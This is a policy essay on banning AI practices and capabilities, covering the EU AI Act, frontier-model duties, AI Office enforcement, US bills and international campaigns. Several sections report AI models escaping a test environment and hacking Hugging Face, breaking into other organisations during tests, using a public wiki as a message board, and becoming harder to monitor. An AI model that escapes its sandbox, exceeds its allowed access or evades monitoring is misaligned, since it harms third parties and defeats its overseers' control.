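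South Korea has no prohibited tier, but it uses criminal law against some of the harms that the EU's list covers. In August 2024 the public learned that Telegram users were sharing sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls and students on a huge scale. About a month later, parliament made it a crime to possess or watch such images, with up to three years in prison, and raised the penalty for making them. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph can therefore be punished in South Korea. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to him, but it does penalize the company that sold him the app.

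### A treaty that leaves bans to each state

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. In 2021, an expert committee had suggested that the treaty provide for bans or moratoria on the most dangerous uses, such as biometric systems that could lead to mass surveillance and social scoring used to decide who gets essential services.

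The negotiators included countries from outside Europe, and the United States in particular did not want binding rules for private companies. Campaigners wanted the treaty to cover companies fully and to have no exemption for national security. The final treaty does not list banned uses. Article 16(4) requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States may choose how to deal with companies, and they don't have to apply the treaty to national security.

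A government can therefore comply by assessing the matter and deciding against a ban. The clause still has some value because campaigners can ask a government to show its assessment. It also let countries with very different laws sign the same treaty, and some of them probably would not have signed one with a fixed list of bans.

| Practice | EU | Texas | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Tool banned if made for the purpose or lacking adequate safeguards | Tool banned if this is its sole intent | Making, possessing and watching them are crimes |
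| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government | No ban |
| Harmful manipulation | Banned if it is the aim or the effect | Banned if self-harm, violence or crime is the aim | No ban |
| Biometric identification by police | Live use banned, with exceptions | Government use restricted if it infringes people's rights | High-impact |
| Emotion recognition at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Dropped from the bill | No ban |

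### Where bans are adopted and where they last

Lawmakers have most readily banned practices that no powerful domestic group wanted to keep. Government social scoring is the clearest example. The EU and Texas banned it, the Council of Europe's early plans included a ban, and hardly any Western government admitted to wanting it. Sexual deepfakes have obvious victims and few public defenders, and scandals determined when lawmakers in South Korea and the EU acted. San Francisco and Boston banned facial recognition when their police were not using it.

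These bans seem to last as long as that remains true. New Orleans and Virginia reversed theirs within two years, once police could argue that the technology would help solve violent crimes. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, all from a short period. San Francisco's ban has survived despite the pressure.

The EU's bans are harder to repeal than a city ordinance. Repeal takes a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, compared with four votes in New Orleans. But the Digital Omnibus changed Article 5 within months, and EDRi warns that any political majority could use the same shortcut to weaken the Act's protections. The ban on live facial recognition is probably the most likely to be weakened, because police forces want the technology and each government can adopt the exceptions by national law and exempt its police from fines.

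## Why the Act regulates frontier models instead of banning them

The AI Act deals with the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid through a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. The chapter puts the strictest duties on the most capable models, often called frontier models. None of the Act's ten prohibitions bans the release of a model because of such dangers. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models.

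### A law written around uses

In the proposal, a system's level of risk depended on its intended purpose. This works for software that ranks job applicants, because the provider knows what the software is for. A large language model can rank applicants, write poems and look for security holes, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for. Such models existed in 2021, but few people outside the industry had used one.

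A Council draft from late 2021 would have left general-purpose AI largely outside the law. By 6 December 2022, EU governments wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to it and left the details to the Commission. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, writes that general-purpose models became a separate category only at the end of the negotiations, under pressure from the public's rapid adoption of generative AI.

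In June 2023, Parliament went further than the Council. It wanted the developer of any "foundation model", its term for a large model trained on broad data, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The two institutions disagreed about how many duties developers should have, but neither proposed banning models with particular capabilities, so neither had such a ban to give up in negotiations.

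A ban on frontier models would also have been hard to write, because legislators looking for a tested definition of a dangerous capability would have found very little. The Act's prohibitions grew out of a debate about dignity, surveillance and discrimination, and the Commission's expert group had cut its section on long-term risks to a footnote in 2019. Anthropic published its first policy linking safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities in September 2023, less than three months before the final negotiation.

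### The dispute over binding duties

OpenAI was already lobbying EU officials before it released ChatGPT. In a paper it sent them in September 2022, which *Time* magazine published the following June, it argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would try to comply with the law but might leave the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

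The argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models also appealed to governments that hoped their countries would produce leading AI companies. France had Mistral, a start-up founded in April 2023, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral, held shares in it and spoke out against strict rules. The news site Euractiv reported that Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November 2023 because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models.

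About a week later, Reuters reported on a joint paper in which the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish model cards, documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself.

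This argument has a practical weakness. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repair the model, so a law that regulates only the chatbot makes the company answer for faults that only the model's developer can fix. The argument is also weaker for dangers that can arise without a further product, such as when a model helps its user write code to attack a computer network.

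But the three governments represented about 47% of the EU's population and needed only one more country to block the law in the Council.

The negotiators settled the rules for frontier models during the first night of the December talks, before they turned to the prohibitions. Parliament got binding duties, with fines for companies that ignored them, while the three governments got safety duties that applied to far fewer models and a code of practice that companies would help write. No European company appears to have trained a model above the agreed threshold by then, so at first the strictest duties would fall mainly on American firms.

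### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

The Act applies its strictest rules for models to those with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model falls into this category mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore regulates models by capability, but it imposes duties rather than a ban.

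Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learned from), then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, while a model with half as many parameters trained on the same number of tokens is below it.

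The proxy can miss capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed close to the leading American models of the time.

The Commission can correct such mistakes. As Ho-Dac explains, it can designate a model on its own initiative, and a provider can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, whereas changing Article 5 takes new legislation.

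Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

These duties add to those for all general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. They have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

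### Companies set their own limits

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, governments and campaigners. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

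The safety chapter sets out a procedure for models with systemic risk:

1. The company writes a framework that explains how it will assess and limit risks.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
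4. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, which must include levels of dangerous capability and a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model reaches the market.

Suppose a company decides that any model that can guide a novice through making a known virus needs special safeguards before release. Tests show that its new model can do this, so the company adds filters, finds that they block nearly all such requests, and releases the model. A competitor might instead set the threshold at helping trained biologists create new viruses. It could then release an equally capable model with weaker filters, as long as it could justify its criteria.

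The fifth step is the closest the EU comes to a capability ban, because a company that judges the risk unacceptable should stop. But the company makes that judgement itself, using limits it sets, and it does not need the AI Office's approval before release. It has to explain those limits to the AI Office and then keep to them.

Letting each company set its own limits made sense in 2025 because nobody knew enough to write one limit for all of them, and the companies' reports would let the AI Office compare different approaches. The weakness is that a company with strict limits may fall months behind a rival with looser ones.

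### Who can take a model off the market

Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce these rules. The table shows the powers listed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) and what is publicly known about their use.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 providers from August; later ones to OpenAI and Anthropic |
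| 92 | Test a model, or have experts test it, and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Before using Article 93, the Commission will usually hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

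AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) describes the EU's view that the threat of "massive fines or even bans" makes the law powerful enough. Such a ban would apply to one company's model after the Commission had examined it, whereas Article 5 forbids a whole category in advance. The ban would also apply only in the EU. The Commission cannot order a company to stop training a model in California or retrieve an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

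The maximum fine for frontier models is surprisingly low compared with the one for prohibited practices. A company risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover if its image generator lacks adequate filters against sexual deepfakes, but only up to 3% if its language model lacks adequate safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Legislators set the higher maximum for practices on the Act's prohibited list, which has never included the danger from frontier models.

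### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers during a crisis. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI case from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

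The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. Constantin quotes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, though she may have meant a later round.

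In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Code of Practice gives signatories two to 15 days to first report a serious incident, depending on the type of harm, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before they confirmed it publicly.

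OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

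The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies, though some news reports call this an investigation. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report covered in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies may have a defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market, and both companies' models caused the damage during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that defence holds, the Act does not cover one of the most dangerous moments, when a developer first tests a system more capable than any it has sold. A capability ban would have the same gap if it applied only to placing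 a model on the market.

Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In an open letter, three civil society organisations, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell accepted the framework but objected to how the EU was using it. They wanted the Commission to impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary. They also wanted it to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk, who summarises the letter, mentions no demand for a new prohibition.

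### The malware suggestion

The suggestion most relevant to frontier models in the first Article 112 review was one government's proposal to ban AI made to create or spread malware that threatens critical infrastructure, databases or people's rights. The European Commission thought existing laws were probably enough, but marked the issue for further monitoring.

In a footnote, it named two laws as examples. One is a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, which requires member states to punish people who deliberately make or sell programs designed mainly for such attacks. Anyone who sells a malware generator to criminals is therefore probably already committing a crime. The other, the Cyber Solidarity Act, is less relevant because it mainly helps countries detect and respond to attacks.

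The Commission's answer was reasonable for the ban the government had suggested. But that ban depended on a system's purpose, so it would not have covered a general model that happens to be very good at breaking into computers. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because OpenAI had not built its models to produce malware. The Commission published its answer on 20 May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed that attack.

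Legislators could have covered general models by copying the rule on sexual deepfakes, which also bans systems that foreseeably produce the forbidden output and lack adequate safeguards. Such a rule would be harder to apply to malware, because a security tester and an attacker may ask for the same code, and a filter cannot easily check who owns the target computer.

### The case for managing the risk

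Dual use is the best argument against banning cyber capabilities. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal exploit it. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. If the EU banned such models, European defenders could lose them while attackers elsewhere kept using them.

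It is also hard to decide which models a ban should cover. Test results depend on how hard the testers try, and users may later find ways to get more out of a model than its developer did. A limit on training compute is easy to check but can miss capable models, as DeepSeek's model shows. Legislators could set a limit too low and ban useful products, or set it too high and give false reassurance. Companies and the AI Office can adjust their criteria much faster than Parliament and the Council can amend Article 5.

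Finally, banning a frontier model would remove all its uses, including those in programming, medicine and research, and most of those uses have nothing to do with the danger. The ban on emotion recognition at work only stops employers from using one kind of software.

### The case for a ban

Managing a risk means accepting some failures and learning from them. This works for a biased hiring tool because the employer can correct it and compensate the applicants. But fines and recalls would come too late for an engineered pandemic, and the company responsible could never pay for the damage.

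Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits worth 100 billion euros but could enable a catastrophe costing 100 trillion. Releasing it is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,000. Tests can hardly establish that the chance is that low. Just to show with 95% confidence that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and the result covers only the kinds of attack they tried. A developer that cannot show the risk is low enough has no good argument against keeping the model off the market.

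Dual use is also a weaker argument against banning some capabilities than others. Many people have good reasons to look for software flaws, but very few need step-by-step help to make a virus more contagious. Legislators could require developers to remove or reliably block that ability while leaving the model on the market. Such a rule would resemble the one for image generators, and its value would depend on whether anyone could check that the removal or block worked.

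The two approaches also differ in who bears the burden of proof. At present a company can release a model based on its own assessment. The Commission can demand that it reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A ban on a dangerous capability, with an exception for proven safeguards, would keep a model with that capability off the market until its developer had shown that its safeguards work. With 36 evaluators for more than 30 providers, that difference could determine which models people in the EU can use.

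## Proposals to ban dangerous AI capabilities

A capability ban forbids building or releasing a system because of what it can do, whatever its developer intends. The AI Act has no such ban for frontier models, but American legislators have tried to adopt one since 2024, and international campaigns have also pushed for one. New York's governor signed one into law in December 2025, then signed a bill removing it three months later.

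### Red lines and superintelligence

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories ask governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the MEP Brando Benifei.

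The signatories do not endorse any particular red line. Some of the organisers' examples concern uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Others concern capabilities, and would prohibit deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction, and developing systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of them. Scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions. Leaving the definitions open probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it postponed the hardest part. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, came up at every workshop they held. That is weak evidence that governments could agree, because the campaign convened the workshops and it is much easier to agree on a topic than on a threshold.

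The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, followed on 22 October 2025. Its signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. They want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

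The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the other 95% may want anything from light rules to a ban, or have no opinion.

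One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since the prohibition would end once both conditions were met. But the signatories did not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, and a determined minority could keep the prohibition in place for decades.

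### California and New York

California's legislature had already passed a narrower ban in August 2024. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A developer could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill defined critical harms as:

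- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The ban also applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

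This was a standard rather than a rule in Kaplow's sense, because a court would have decided afterwards whether a risk had been unreasonable. The developer would have tested its own model under its own safety protocol, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop.

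*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed SB 1047. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the bill would have stifled innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted a law based on empirical evidence about how AI was developing.

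Newsom's point about size is sound, but it supports covering more models rather than dropping the ban on releasing dangerous ones. His point about settings matches how the AI Act treats most software, but that approach suits a hiring tool better than a model that could help someone make a weapon at home. His demand for evidence is harder to judge. Newsom wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, so the evidence would have to come from tests of what models can do, which the bill would have required. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that voluntary commitments by companies "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", according to his office.

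The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 with a similar ban. Large developers could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. The ban also covered developers' own use of their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition that legislators amend it.

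The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, omits the bar. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that legislators also removed the annual outside audit and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Most of the new text follows a transparency law that California adopted after the veto.

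From January 2027, large AI developers in New York must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, so a promise not to release certain models becomes enforceable. But the company decides what to promise, as under the EU's Code of Practice.

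### A bill in Congress and talks at the UN

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the broadest ban. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

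Its definition of superintelligence is much broader than the one in the 2025 press release. It includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this may already cover models on the market, since the best ones match skilled people at programming, mathematics and much else. In a case that could end in a prison sentence, a court would have to decide which humans and which tasks the legislators meant.

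Diplomats at the UN discussed the danger but did not agree on a ban. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States and China reached only a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents.

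In November, about five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights. Neither article mentions a prohibition in the draft.

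| Proposal | What it would forbid | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Releasing or using a large model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, New York | The same, with a different definition of harm | Bar removed in March 2026 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | To be negotiated | No international agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | No government has adopted it |
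| Sanders–Casar bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence; advanced development during a pause | Announced in September 2026 |

### The case against these bans

Opponents of sweeping restrictions often argue that China would continue while the United States slowed down. If superintelligence is as powerful as the campaigners fear, a country that stops alone may leave the technology to a less careful rival. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union and that the same was possible now. An AI treaty may be harder to verify, however, because inspectors could count missiles, while a training run takes place inside a data centre that may look like any other. A government that suspects its rival of cheating also has a strong reason to cheat.

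Enforcement would also require monitoring computing power, even within one country. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify certain customers, ask whether they planned to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. A ban on development would need at least that much monitoring, probably worldwide.

A ban would also forgo whatever the forbidden systems would have achieved. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. The Future of Life Institute responds that specialised tools can deliver cures and clean energy without superintelligence. Nobody can test either claim in advance, and scientists already do research with the general-purpose models that worry campaigners.

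These objections are much stronger against a ban on superintelligence than against a ban on one dangerous ability. A company that stops its model from helping amateurs make nerve agents loses hardly any sales to a Chinese competitor, and neither government benefits if more people can make them. A narrow ban could therefore be worthwhile even if other countries did not join, although it would protect less.

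### A hypothetical clause on weapons

Suppose legislators wrote such a ban in a single sentence:

> No developer may make an AI model available to others if the model gives novices substantial help towards making or using a weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

Almost everyone would support this aim. The difficulty is in applying it to a particular model.

Whether a model's help is "substantial" has to be judged against a baseline. SB 1047 excluded information that people could reasonably find elsewhere, and the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar exclusion. But a model can help a great deal using only public information, by gathering scattered facts and spotting a beginner's mistakes. A better baseline is how far the same person would get with a search engine and a textbook.

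Researchers can measure that difference in a controlled trial using harmless tasks that require similar skills. Hong and colleagues did so with 153 novices in a real laboratory, and reported in February 2026 that AI models from mid-2025 had made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring about those models, but a trial of that size can miss a substantial difference. If 6% of novices succeed without AI, and the law treats a doubling to 12% as substantial, a trial with about 75 people in each group would miss a real doubling roughly three times out of four. Detecting it four times out of five would require about 360 people in each group, and the developer would probably have released a newer model before the trial finished.

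A regulator would therefore have to rely on quicker tests, such as asking specialists to grade a model's answers. These tests measure what the model knows, which is only a proxy for what a novice could do with its help. The regulator would also have to define "novice", because a biology graduate may be able to use an answer that a lawyer would not understand.

The developer knows its model best but has the most to lose from a bad result, so it should not be the only one to test the model. An authority could choose an accredited laboratory to do the testing and charge the developer for the work. New York's amended law already makes large developers pay their regulator's costs. The test questions would have to stay secret, because developers could prepare their models for a published test and attackers could get hints from it. Outsiders would then have to trust the results without being able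 to check them.

Laboratories will inevitably get some results wrong, and the two kinds of error have very different consequences. If a laboratory wrongly judges a model dangerous, its developer loses some months of sales, and a second laboratory can correct the mistake. If a laboratory wrongly clears a model, an authority may still be able to shut it down, but only if it runs on the developer's own computers and someone notices in time. This difference favours a strict threshold with a fast appeal. The law would also have to count every test. If each test misses a dangerous model one time in five, a developer allowed to keep retesting has a 49% chance of getting it through within three independent attempts.

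As drafted, the clause does not cover internal use. This gap matters less for this danger because a company's staff are few and identifiable, though thieves could steal the model. It would be serious in a ban on systems that escape human control, because such systems can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered internal use other than testing, so they might not have applied to that attack either.

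A ban on dangerous capabilities would be harder to apply to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it to stop refusing requests, so its developer would have to test it with its safeguards removed. If it failed, the developer could not release it, although a company could still offer an equally capable closed model behind filters. This favours companies that keep their models closed and disadvantages researchers and small firms. Developers could avoid the problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, if this removes the ability and not just the obvious answers. Legislators would also have to decide who is responsible for a modified copy. SB 1047 left the original developer with duties for copies until someone else had spent more than $10 million, and a large amount of computing power, on retraining.

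The 2026 ban on sexual images offers a partial model. A provider can be liable either because it intended the system to produce such images, or because the output was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were inadequate. The intent test would work just as well for weapons. A company that advertised a chatbot to help people poison others would be easy to prosecute, probably under existing criminal law.

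The second route depends on inspectors being able to recognize the forbidden output. An inspector who asks an image generator for a nude picture can tell at once whether it has made one, and can repeat the test many times. If the inspector asks for instructions to build a weapon, the result is several pages of text. Only a specialist can judge whether they are correct, and nobody can safely check by following them. An attacker could also split the project into dozens of questions that could pass for ordinary student questions.

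An inspector could still check repeatedly whether a model refuses a secret list of requests, and a clause based on that test would be enforceable. But it would ban models with poor filters without banning the underlying ability, much like the rule for general image generators.

### What companies can already measure and stop

Some developers already apply such thresholds to their own models. The Global Call's organisers quote OpenAI's commitment to stop developing any model with a critical level of cyber capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types and a higher one for novel ones. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed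 the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability.

So companies can sort models into rough levels of danger, at least well enough to base decisions on them. In the autumn of 2026 they also showed that they could pause or delay training. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, described a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

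These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. They are much less evidence that thresholds work, because neither company paused because of a dangerous-capability test. OpenAI was responding to a security failure, and Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. The pauses were also short. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

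In both cases the company itself decided when to stop and for how long. No regulator currently controls that decision. A legal ban would give it to an authority, which would need to know that a training run was under way and have its own access to the test results.

### Two bans adopted before widespread harm

The ban on sexual deepfakes followed the Grok scandal, and South Korea's tougher criminal law followed a similar one. A ban on catastrophic capabilities would come too late if it also followed a scandal, but two older bans suggest that a scandal is not always necessary.

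In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army was then known to have used such weapons widely. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against them for years, and in May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy that September.

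Nineteen European countries agreed to ban human cloning before it had harmed anyone. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In January 1998, the 19 countries signed a Council of Europe protocol that prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another.

Both bans had a trigger, though neither needed widespread harm. The cloning of Dolly turned a distant idea into front-page news, and the Human Rights Watch report described actual weapons. Apparently, a convincing demonstration can build some of the support for a ban that a scandal would. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was such a demonstration for AI, since the Security Council discussed frontier AI two months later.

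The two bans also required little sacrifice from the countries that accepted them. Armies kept the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Scientists kept cloning animals, and the protocol left each country to define "human being", so it did not settle the dispute over embryo research. When the UN tried to write a worldwide treaty on cloning, governments split over whether to ban that research too. In 2005 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The Global Call's organisers cite this declaration as a success, but it is at least as much a warning of what can happen when supporters of a ban cannot agree on how broad it should be.

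The comparison with AI fails mainly because both protocols depend on purpose. A laser that can blind remains legal if its makers designed it to measure distances, and the laser protocol expressly exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military use. A laboratory with all the skills needed to clone a person breaks no rule unless it tries to clone one. Like the ban on nudification apps, the protocols ban weapons and acts. A frontier model's ability to help with a weapon, by contrast, is usually a by-product of its general knowledge of biology or chemistry, which developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving.

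Autonomous weapons are a closer test of what happens when powerful states want the technology. Governments have discussed them for over a decade under the same convention that produced the laser protocol. In 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution on them, and only five voted against it in committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That November, a conference in Geneva still ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Legal AF, *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE*, 2026).
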